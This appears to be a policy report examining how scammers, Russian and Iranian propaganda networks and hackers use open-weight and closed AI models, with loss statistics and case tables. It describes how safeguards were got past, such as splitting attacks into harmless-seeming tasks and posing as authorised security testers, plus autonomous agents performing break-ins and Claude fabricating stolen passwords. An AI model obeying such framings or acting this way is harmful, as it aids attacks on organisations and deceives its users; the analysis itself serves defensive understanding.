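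The program includes a role-play chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. The chatbot stores facts that a worker gives it about a profession, so someone with little schooling can pass for an engineer or a banker over weeks of conversation. A second chatbot, also on GPT-4, searches the web, and a third runs on Google's Gemini.

A provider would struggle to recognise any of this as fraud, since it may see only a friendly message to translate or a question about how engineers talk. Di Girolamo suggests that AI companies verify customers' identities before giving them API access, and that translation companies watch for unusual volumes and origins of requests.

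The makers of these programs advertise them to Chinese businesses expanding abroad, and some customers may be such businesses. The code shows only which models a program can call, not how often scammers call them. This caution applies particularly to CloudSeven, a program for monitoring workers' screens. It can connect to more than 20 AI developers and hosting services, including closed models such as Claude and Grok and open-weight ones such as Llama and Qwen. Di Girolamo notes that someone who loses access to one can easily switch to another. But CloudSeven calls them all through APIs, so even the open-weight models would usually be running on the computers of a company that could cut the customer off.

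### How much of the loss involves AI

Estimates of total losses differ widely. INTERPOL cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance figure of $442 billion worldwide for 2025. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that people in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand lost between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion that year, as McPherson reported for Reuters in July 2026. UNODC (2024) had estimated losses of $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023, but that estimate excluded Australia and New Zealand, so some of the increase comes from adding those two countries.

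American figures are lower and more reliable because they add up individual complaints. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts total losses from internet crime at $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. It lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime (United States, 2025) | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | AI share |
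|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise, such as fake orders from a boss | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance fraud and false emergencies | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Impersonation of government | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $20,877m | $893m | 4.3% |

Calls from a supposed relative in distress, probably the best-known use of cloned voices, account for only a little over $5 million of this. The bureau did not track AI separately in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to report yet.

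The true share could be well above or below 4.3 per cent. The FBI adds the "AI Related" label to another type of crime, and victims often can't know whether it applies. The bureau argues that the gap between the $632 million labelled as AI-related and the more than $8 billion in all investment fraud shows how many victims fail to realise that AI was involved. Victims probably do miss many cases, because a message that AI has translated well looks like any other. But the gap would be just as large if most of the scammers had used no AI. Some cases may also have the label for the wrong reason, such as a fake investment scheme that advertised an AI trading system.

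Even a correct label would not show that AI caused the loss. The Sawyers, in Australia, lost more than $2.5 million to a man who had a British accent and knew financial terms well, according to UN News (2026). He may have had help from a role-play chatbot, or he may have learned the terms by working in a bank.

INTERPOL repeats an estimate that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable. The estimate comes from Chainalysis's work on cryptocurrency scams, and it may overstate AI's effect because large, successful gangs are presumably more likely to buy AI tools. Complaints to the FBI show no comparable increase in losses per victim. In investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 where the complaint mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. In romance fraud, it was about $30,000 with AI and $40,000 overall. AI might still have a large effect on profits by bringing in more victims without taking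 more from each.

No one knows how much of the $893 million involved open models. The FBI's categories do not distinguish them from closed ones, and a victim would be unlikely to know which kind was used. Haotian AI's revenue shows only what scammers paid for the program, not what they stole with it.

### Cheap labour, closed services and missing records

The argument that open weights add little to fraud seems right for text, at least for now. The compounds already have workers whom they pay little or nothing, and closed services translate for them and coach them, so an open language model would replace something that already works. KT Smart Translation is fairly direct evidence of this.

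It is less convincing for live video. InsightFace says it licenses its commercial face-swapping product only to organisations it has vetted. Without the free version, Haotian AI's makers would have had to find another model or train their own, which they might have managed. Compounds can also stage video calls without AI. Some have built sets with flags and put scammers in uniform to pass as officials, but staging cannot reproduce the face of a particular person the victim knows.

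The main reply to the cheap-labour argument is that a scammer who runs a model on their own computer has no account to ban and leaves no records with a provider. Losing the ability to ban accounts matters somewhat. If KT's customers all reach GPT-4 through KT's own account, OpenAI could cut them all off by closing it. They would then need a substitute, and open models guarantee that one is always available. But bans elsewhere in the business have had mixed results. Haotian AI kept selling after its main Telegram channel disappeared in December 2025, which happened after WIRED had asked Telegram about it.

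The loss of an AI company's logs matters less in fraud than in the private production of abuse images, because fraud leaves many other traces. There is a victim, usually with a long chat history, and a payment. In one recent case, an FBI agent relied on statements from people held in the compounds and on evidence collected there. American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals, and the authorities seized $700 million in cryptocurrency. Nothing in 404 Media's account of the case suggests that investigators needed an AI company's logs.

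Haotian AI also creates records, although it runs on an open model. Customers pay into wallets that Chainalysis can trace, and in chats with the seller they share photographs of the people they want to impersonate. Police would learn a great deal from seizing those chats, but they cannot get them by sending a legal request to a cooperative company. Convicting the sellers is also difficult. Erin West, a former prosecutor who now runs an anti-scam organisation, told 404 Media that prosecutors would have to prove that a seller knew its customers were scammers or deliberately looked away.

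The balance could change if Ling Li is right and language models take over the later stages of the conversation. A compound is easy to notice because it fills whole buildings, and its workers sometimes escape and testify. A few people running the same number of conversations from a rented flat would be much harder to find, and they would have no captive workers to testify against them. If they used a closed model, the provider's logs would be one of the few records left, but an open model would leave investigators with little except the victims' messages and payments.

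## Propaganda: a Russian network that runs its own models

CopyCop, which many researchers call Storm-1516, is a Russian network of websites that pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. Most of their articles are real news stories that a language model has rewritten, often with a pro-Russian slant. Occasionally a site publishes an invented scandal about a Western or Ukrainian politician, and pro-Russian influencers spread it on social media. Scam compounds seem content with closed services for text, but CopyCop runs open-weight models on its own servers.

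*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the American security company Recorded Future, gives the fullest account of the network's own models. The company thinks the operator of the network's websites is very likely John Mark Dougan, a former US sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow. He has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

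### The websites

In three days in May 2024, CopyCop registered 120 new sites, mostly for the American elections. In 2025 it had added at least 300 more by September. Of these, 94 targeted Germany's federal election, about 140 posed as French media and 35 posed as American local news. Others targeted Canada, Norway and Armenia. A made-up fact-checking organisation called Truefact published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, none of which the network had used before. Language models make this sort of expansion easier because CopyCop's staff don't need to know the languages they publish in.

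The number of sites is a poor measure of how many people read them. Only six of the 35 American sites had carried one of CopyCop's own fakes or appeared on social media. The other 29 published only rewritten news. Recorded Future thinks the network keeps such sites in reserve until it needs one. Months of ordinary articles then make a fake published there look as if it came from a real newspaper.

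So the language model mostly writes filler. The scandals usually appear as faked videos, forged documents or interviews with supposed whistleblowers. SGDSN, the French government's national security secretariat, says some of the videos feature amateur actors. In June 2024 Recorded Future judged that people had probably written the targeted articles too.

### How researchers identified the models

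CopyCop seems to have used OpenAI's models at first. In January 2025 Dougan complained at a round table in Moscow that there were no very good models to "amplify Russian news". He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on, and he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama, meaning one stripped of its safeguards.

Recorded Future found other clues that the network runs its own models. In February 2025, one of the fake American sites published an article in which the model's output gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. In March, a web address linked to Dougan showed the login page of a program for chatting with self-hosted models. In an interview with French television, Dougan said he did not rely on commercial services, and a script visible on screen invoked a program for running open-weight models locally.

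From this the company concluded that CopyCop was probably using one of two popular stripped copies of a small Llama 3 model. This is the weakest step in its reasoning, because the date in the article only roughly matches the March 2023 limit that the company gives for the original model, models are often wrong about such dates, and the company picked the two candidates because they were the most downloaded. The broader conclusion that the network itself runs some stripped version of Llama is much better supported, though a good deal of the evidence is what Dougan chose to say or show.

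The network often published its output carelessly. An "exclusive" about Russian plans to attack Ukrainian cities ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Another article included the model's request for clearer instructions. Recorded Future suspects that removing the refusals also damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, which would be a disadvantage of using an open-weight model. This may be right, but small models from 2024 make such mistakes even with their refusals intact. The operators could have caught most of the mistakes with a simple text search, so they apparently don't care very much. They could also switch to one of the far better open-weight models released since.

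### What a hack revealed

On 10 November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's computers, including chats, emails and a reconstruction of the program he had built to mass-produce articles with AI. Bernhard (2026), in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*, writes that the group's workings had been largely invisible until then. His outlet, the German investigative newsroom CORRECTIV, checked samples of the data where it could. CORRECTIV's source said the data was incomplete.

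The leak confirms that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise paid for Dougan's work. According to *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Hock, 2026), a man whom earlier press reports placed in a GRU sabotage unit regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for the fake websites in 2022 and 2023, before Llama 3 existed. The claim that the GRU also paid for the AI servers is based on earlier findings by the Washington Post and the US Treasury.

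*Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes a man who by 2026 was broke, largely forgotten and furious about Russian internet censorship, though Bernhard still counts him as part of the team. With or without him, the operation continued, trying to stir up voters before two German state elections in 2026. *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (YAC News, 2026) reports that it also spread fakes about three Democratic candidates for the US Senate.

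### Two campaigns on ChatGPT

A month before the hack, on 8 October, OpenAI announced that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind two influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

Dark Clark ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist, but it had real employees in the region, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but they also meddled in Argentine and Bolivian politics. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording they released during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut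 off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim.

The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for recordings. But they mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Because these reports discussed pay scales, hiring and dismissals, OpenAI thinks the Russians controlled the centre and were not just watching it or working for it.

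The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran to real publications. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that nearly 100 articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and help with the pitches. They also used it to write batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

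### What investigators could see

OpenAI could describe how both campaigns worked internally because the operators had OpenAI accounts. Comparable material about CopyCop became public only because somebody broke into Dougan's computers.

| | Campaigns on ChatGPT | CopyCop's own models |
|---|---|---|
| How outsiders learned which model it was | The provider's own records | Mistakes in articles, and Dougan's public remarks |
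| Prompts and unpublished drafts | Visible to OpenAI | Hidden from everyone outside |
| Organisation and money | Partly visible in reports written with ChatGPT | Partly visible in hacked chats |
| What a provider can do | Close accounts and tell the authorities | Nothing |

Other campaigns that used open or locally run models have also been discovered by accident. In 2025 researchers obtained leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the company seems to use AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) links GoLaxy's public AI platform to the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, but this doesn't establish that the covert work used that model.

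In a case from February 2026, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about covert campaigns. Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials* says that OpenAI learned from these requests about an effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models. OpenAI could not observe the local models directly.

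These cases show that public reports may be a poor guide to which models propagandists prefer. Providers of closed models look for misuse and publish what they find, while a campaign run on private servers usually becomes public only when someone makes a mistake or gets hacked.

A provider also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI did not tie Dark Clark to a particular Russian agency. In an earlier case involving the pro-Kremlin outlet Rybar, The Record reported that the company could not confirm how text from its model reached social media. Banning accounts doesn't always stop operators either. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the Dark Clark operators used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian campaign that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts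 for other companies' video models.

### Whether the models changed the effect

CopyCop's move to its own models does not seem to have increased its readership. In June 2024, its AI-written articles got little or no amplification on social media. In 2025, most of its American sites still got none. These findings use different measures and cover different sites, so they can't rule out a small change, but Recorded Future describes the improvements in the network's methods as marginal.

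The company nevertheless considers CopyCop's impact significant compared with that of other Russian networks, because its targeted fakes regularly spread widely. NewsGuard, which tracks false claims, found that Storm-1516 had overtaken the state broadcasters RT and Sputnik as a source of falsehoods about the war in 2025, according to Odessa Journal's *Storm-1516*. Influencers and faked videos seem to explain most of this success, so a better or worse model for rewriting news would hardly affect it.

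Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence campaigns for OpenAI, makes the same point about campaigns in general. He told LAist that AI helps with volume and translation but not with the main difficulty, which is getting content in front of people credibly. OpenAI has an interest in playing down what its product can do for propagandists, but its figures support his claim. One Russian campaign used an AI newsreader on YouTube and TikTok. OpenAI (2025) counted about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos and found no sign that anyone had shared them further or that the media had picked them up. OpenAI had originally rated the campaign higher because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites, but French investigators and others later showed that these were probably fictional.

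The October 2026 campaigns had more impact. OpenAI scores impact from 1 to 6, and few campaigns get more than a 2. It gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5. Operators have reason to exaggerate in reports to their boss, but official denials and newspaper fact-checks are independent evidence that the campaigns' claims had spread. Both campaigns got their reach by relying on other people's credibility, through real editors in one case and a front organization with real staff in the other. OpenAI said both closely resembled complex operations from before AI.

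Distribution would matter less if AI text were much more persuasive than what propagandists wrote before. Laboratory studies suggest that language models can write persuasive propaganda, but evidence from real campaigns is scarce. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DCWeekly, an earlier site of Dougan's, before and after it adopted generative AI. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. But the survey participants might never have come across the articles otherwise, and the site adopted AI before Llama 3 existed, so the study did not test text from that model. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it is unclear whether those campaigns change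 public opinion.

### Articles that only machines read

All these measures of reach count people, but some researchers think many fake sites may be meant to influence search engines and chatbots. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reports on a network of fake local news sites covering 14 American states. The researchers who found it believe its makers want chatbots to absorb the articles and favour certain candidates. The newsletter writer endhitz, in *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo*, argues that low engagement is therefore the wrong thing to measure, and says most major chatbots already cite sanctioned Russian state media.

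If this is right, CopyCop's 29 apparently idle American sites may not be idle. Its stories spread between websites without much human help. The article about Russian attack plans, for example, passed from CopyCop to a second Russian network and then to a third, which gives a search engine several apparent sources for one made-up story. An operator who needs a huge volume of text and does not care about style would also benefit most from a free model that no provider can cut off.

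There is still little evidence that this works. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) says that chatbots "occasionally" link to material from foreign information operations, which could mean one answer in twenty or one in ten thousand. The risk is probably greatest for obscure questions, where a chatbot finds few other sources, and much smaller for widely covered events such as a presidential election. A chatbot may also link to this material without presenting its claims as true.

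### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct test of whether the open model helped CopyCop would be to compare how far its articles spread before and after Dougan changed models, if the hacked files reveal when he did. Researchers would have to allow for changes in the network's influencers, since a popular new account could easily have a larger effect than a new model. A clear rise in readership with the same influencers would be good evidence that the open model had helped.

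Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help the Chinese user plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. If investigators found that an open model had then produced the plan, and that the campaign had reached many people because of it, this would show that the open model had an effect that ChatGPT's refusal would otherwise have prevented. The evidence would be weaker if a campaign lost its ChatGPT accounts and kept its audience by switching to a local model, because it might have done equally well with a few human writers.

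Researchers could ask chatbots the same questions before and after a batch of false sites appears and check whether the answers change. To attribute a change to open-weight models, they would also need to know that the operators could not have produced the same volume of text through a paid service. Otherwise, even a large effect might come from cheap text in general, which closed models also supply.

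## Which models hackers have used in known operations

Hackers can now choose between closed AI models and open-weight ones that are nearly as good. Outsiders have identified the model used in few operations, because a hacked company can see what the attacker did to its systems but not what was running on the attacker's computer.

The table lists the best-known cases, along with a university prototype that many people at first mistook for a criminal tool. "Hosted" means the attacker reached an open-weight model through a company's API.

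| Date | Actor | Model | Open or closed | What the model did | Result | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | APT28, a Russian state group (LameHug) | Qwen 2.5-Coder | Open, hosted | Wrote commands for collecting documents | Sent to Ukrainian government bodies | Malware samples |
| August 2025 | New York University researchers (PromptLock) | gpt-oss-20b | Open, local | Wrote scripts to copy and encrypt files | No victims | Sample on a malware-checking site |
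| September 2025 | Chinese state group | Claude | Closed | 80 to 90 per cent of the work | A few of about 30 targets breached | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Reported May 2026 | Criminal group | Unknown | Unknown | Helped find a flaw and write an exploit | Mistakes probably spoiled the attack | Traces in the code |
| August–September 2026 | Probable Chinese spies | GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 | Open, hosting unknown | Nearly the whole break-in | Access or data at 10 organisations | The attackers' own logs |
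| September–October 2026 | Chinese-speaking criminal | DeepSeek, Claude Code | Apparently both | Nearly the whole break-in | More than 100 companies breached | Exposed server |
| Reported November 2026 | Russian-speaking hackers (exploit_agent) | Several, unnamed | Probably both | Found flaws, wrote exploits and ran them | Stolen data on the server | Exposed server |

### A spying campaign run on Claude

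In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and later attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state group. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them.

The operators chose the targets and built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets Claude write and run software. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its likely value. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it. They got past Claude's refusals by splitting the work into innocent-looking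 tasks and pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, closed accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Nearly everything known about the case comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that its report lacked the technical details needed to look for the same attackers elsewhere. But without Anthropic's records, a victim who discovered the break-in would have had little reason to suspect that an AI model had done most of it.

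### Malware that calls a language model

In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, malware sent to government bodies from a hacked email account. The team attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian military intelligence hacking group. Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, found that it posed as an image generator. While the victim typed in descriptions of pictures, the malware used Hugging Face's API to send its own requests to Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The model wrote commands for listing what was on the computer and gathering documents to steal, and the malware ran them.

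A competent programmer could have written the malicious commands in minutes. APT28 may have hoped that antivirus software would miss a program that fetched these commands only after it was running, or the group may just have been experimenting. Although the model was open-weight, the attackers still depended on Hugging Face, which could disable the malware by refusing its requests. To avoid this, they would have had to run the model on their own server or send each victim many gigabytes of weights.

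PromptLock used a model that no company hosted. The Slovak security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. The model wrote scripts that searched for valuable files, copied them and encrypted them. ESET had found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, and noted that it looked unfinished. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype and that they had uploaded it while testing it. PromptLock is therefore good evidence that a small open-weight model can do this work, but it doesn't show which models criminals choose.

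Other malware has used closed models in much the same way as LameHug. In November 2025 Google named LameHug and PROMPTFLUX as the first malware it had seen using language models while running. PROMPTFLUX used Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code. In February 2026 Google described another program, HONESTCUE, that used Gemini to write code for downloading and running more malware. Refusals are probably a minor problem for the makers of such programs, because a request to list files or download something looks like ordinary programming.

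### Agents that carry out the whole break-in

Lawfare's mid-2026 assessment of how attackers used open-weight models became out of date within months. The publication, which covers law and national security, had written that attackers could not simply ask these models to run fully automated campaigns, and that the models were speeding up experts' work.

In November Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described a spying campaign that ran entirely on open-weight models. Unit 42 is the research arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks. The attackers used Cairn, a free program that gives a model a goal and runs it in a loop. In each round, the model reviews the facts established so far, then picks and carries out one action, and Cairn records the result as a new fact. The loop ends when the model decides that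 it has reached the goal or run out of options, or when the operator stops it.

The attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and got access or data at ten of those organisations. Their targets were mostly in the semiconductor supply chain, defence and human rights. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attackers often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal. Each operation took between 20 minutes and more than 50 hours. At an American teachers' union, the attackers reached more than a million member records. At an industry standards body, they overwrote a document that members were voting on.

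Thirteen of the operations used GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). Eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro. The attackers seem to have compared the models, since they switched to Pro to retry targets they had failed to breach with Flash. They told the models that every job was authorised security testing, and neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused.

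Much the same story had worked on Claude a year earlier, so the open-weight models' refusals were not obviously weaker in this respect. But Anthropic could investigate and close the accounts, whereas there is no sign that any supplier or host of GLM or DeepSeek intervened in the 2026 campaign. The two campaigns were about eleven months apart, which fits the estimate by Bengio and colleagues that open-weight models are less than a year behind closed ones. Their success rates are not comparable, because many of the organisations breached in 2026 had elementary weaknesses such as default passwords and old, unpatched flaws. In at least one case, somebody had also collected passwords and network addresses for the model beforehand. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication.

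A criminal campaign that began on 25 September was less selective. In *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, 2026), Reuters identified more than 100 companies whose websites a Chinese-speaking hacker had broken into, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. The hacker gave AI agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions and used them to attack more than 1,200 sites, of which they broke into about one in twelve. A successful break-in typically took 23 hours. Deere found no sign that the intruder had reached sensitive information, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took from the companies overall.

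Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found this hacker by scanning the internet for copies of Cairn that people had left open to anyone. He found about two dozen in malicious use. One owner had stolen a large number of credit card records, and another was trying to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Fagerland was impressed by some of the agents' techniques. In one case, after finding nothing wrong with a company's main application, they tracked down a forgotten control panel and spent hours working out how to exploit a subtle flaw in it.

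The campaign appeared to combine DeepSeek with Claude Code. The Russian news site SecurityLab reported that the DeepSeek version was V4.1 Flash, one of the company's cheaper models (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний*). It is less certain that a Claude model took part, because Claude Code also works with other companies' models, including DeepSeek's. Fagerland put the total cost at about $5,000, or $50 for each company breached, which is affordable for an attacker even when eleven of every twelve attempts fail.

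### Google's reports of September and November

According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, Google's September 2026 report on attackers' use of AI described a criminal group called TeamPCP that had used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass password theft campaign in under six hours. Among the state groups it covered, an Iranian group used AI tools, including Gemini, to find targets' email addresses and translate material for deceptive messages. A Chinese group used Gemini at every stage, from gathering intelligence to building tools and writing propaganda.

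Google saw its first fully automatic attack on real targets between September and November. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which Google found on a server its owners had left exposed. The system monitors updates to popular web software and compares the code before and after each one to locate the flaw, since an update usually changes the faulty part of a program. Its models then write an exploit, which the system runs automatically. Anyone who has not installed the update is still vulnerable. Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than searching for undiscovered flaws.

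*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers left comments in Russian and seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Whether this was the first such attack depends on the definition of "fully automated", since the spies who used Cairn had begun in August and did little beyond naming the target. The server also held stolen data, but some of it may have come from older methods, because ordinary scripts for guessing passwords were stored next to it and the hackers' notes called the automatic system a "pilot".

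Google did not name the models, but said that exploit_agent used several "frontier" models and several that the hackers hosted locally. This almost certainly means a mixture of closed and open-weight models. The configuration file had a place for API keys, which identify a paying customer, so at least part of the work probably went through a company that could have seen it. The locally hosted models are one of the few signs that real criminals have run language models themselves for hacking.

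Other groups use free programs similar to Cairn. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) lists four and mentions an FBI warning on 13 November about one of them, ARTEX. Attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in sectors including finance, government, healthcare and energy. These programs supply the tools and the procedure but not the model, and most work with whichever model the user connects.

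### Criminal chatbots

Since 2023, sellers on underground forums have advertised chatbots made for crime. One of these, Xanthorox, appeared in early 2025 and was advertised as a new model that ran on private servers. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated this description as evidence of what open models were leading to. But in February 2026 Google found that Xanthorox had no model of its own and relied on commercial services whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, those services included Gemini, and the rest of the product was free software. Sellers of such products may also use stolen API keys, so that someone else pays for the model.

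This arrangement makes sense for the seller because a wrapper needs only an account and some instructions that make the model cooperate, not the expensive hardware required to run a good model for hundreds of customers. Most customers cannot tell whether the seller runs its own model. But the provider can shut the product down by closing the account, at least until the seller opens another.

Some criminal chatbots run on open-weight models. The seller of WormGPT, the best known of the early ones, said it used GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products sold under the same name and found that one ran on Grok and the other on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral. These examples are too few to show whether open-weight or closed models are more common, but they show that a seller's description is poor evidence of which model a product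 uses.

Forum discussions point more clearly towards closed services. The American security company CrowdStrike, which monitors criminal forums, found that their users mentioned ChatGPT several times as often as any other model. Mentions may not reflect use, though, because some people say "ChatGPT" when they mean any chatbot, and a post may be a complaint that ChatGPT refused a request. ChatGPT is also the most popular chatbot among the general public, so criminals would mention it most even if the nature of their work had no influence on which model they chose.

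### Why closed models dominate the record

As with propaganda, public reports are more likely to cover hackers who use a closed model than hackers who run a model themselves. For example, Anthropic has given risk scores from 0 to 100 to people who misused its models, based on who they seem to be, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted. The scores draw on activity in Anthropic's chatbot, coding program and API, so they cannot cover a hacker who uses only DeepSeek.

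Known cases can make closed models look more popular among hackers than they are, because misuse of a model on a hacker's own computer leaves traces mainly in malware, on unprotected servers, and on machines that police seize. In a hypothetical example, 100 hacking groups use closed models and another 100 run open-weight models themselves. Providers catch 20 of the groups using closed models. Security companies, working from malware and exposed servers, catch five more groups using closed models and five using open-weight ones. The public record then contains 25 groups that use closed models and five that use open-weight models, even though equal numbers use each.

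Evidence from victims does not correct this, because it seldom identifies the model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May on what Google called the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working exploit for a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. Google recognised the AI's work by features such as a made-up severity score and unusually tidy code, which an open-weight model could have produced as easily as a closed one. Riley reports on a late-summer campaign against PaperCut's print-management software that hit hundreds of organisations. The attackers are believed to have built their exploits with language models, but Riley does not say which ones.

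Attacks by agents may be easier to recognise than attacks in which a person consults a chatbot. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which agents used standard hacking tools but left distinctive traces. Google likewise found that current agents give up stealth for speed, though it expects them to become stealthier. Better detection of agents would reveal more AI-run attacks of every kind, but investigators would still need the attacker's server or the provider's records to learn which model was used.

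### Whether criminals really prefer closed services

Setting aside every case that a provider discovered through its own service reduces the bias. This removes the Claude campaign and most of the state groups on Gemini. Among the remaining operations, open-weight models appear at least as often as closed ones. LameHug used Qwen, the spies who attacked the semiconductor industry used GLM and DeepSeek, and exploit_agent and the hacker who breached 100 companies apparently used a mixture. Other cases also involved DeepSeek. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, reported one in July against Asian organisations, and Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) describes a criminal who got around AI safeguards while stealing passwords and planning telephone fraud. On the closed side, the Israeli company Gambit Security found in August that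 Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, a commercial coding tool, to help break into seven organisations.

These cases make it hard to argue that hackers generally prefer closed models, at least for automated break-ins in the second half of 2026, but they do not show that hackers prefer open-weight models. The 25 operations that Unit 42 studied were probably the work of one person or a small team, so they should count as one choice of supplier rather than 25. Many of the hackers involved spoke Chinese, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China, so DeepSeek may have been the obvious option. Evidence from exposed servers also comes from careless hackers. Nobody has a sample of hackers who protect their servers, and they may choose models differently.

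The bias can inflate closed models' share of known cases, but the Chinese and Iranian groups in Google's September report did use Gemini, even though capable open-weight models were free to download at the time. State hackers have the money and skill to run such a model, and a reason to hide their work from an American company. Some evidently thought Gemini's quality or convenience was worth the risk of detection, or gave the risk little thought. The risk is small when they translate a message or research a target, because the request looks harmless and losing an account matters little. It is larger when an agent sends thousands of requests while attacking a network, which is how Anthropic detected the Chinese group.

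Most of the open-weight cases did not clearly depend on the weights being downloadable. LameHug used Hugging Face's API. Fagerland could estimate a bill for the campaign against 100 companies because providers charge for tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The hacker was therefore presumably buying DeepSeek's output from a company, which could have monitored the requests and closed the account, as Anthropic did. These hackers seem to have been attracted by a cheap service that did not stop them, and a closed model with a negligent provider would have served them equally well.

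Downloadable weights would matter more if DeepSeek started closing hackers' accounts, because the hackers could install the same model on their own hardware, as exploit_agent's operators apparently did with some of their models. No one knows how many hackers already run models themselves, and further reports from providers will not reveal it. Police could help by publishing which models they find on seized computers.

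## GLM-5.3: an open model with advanced hacking ability

GLM-5.3 is Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, one of the open-weight models used in the spying campaign that Unit 42 described. It is much better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits.

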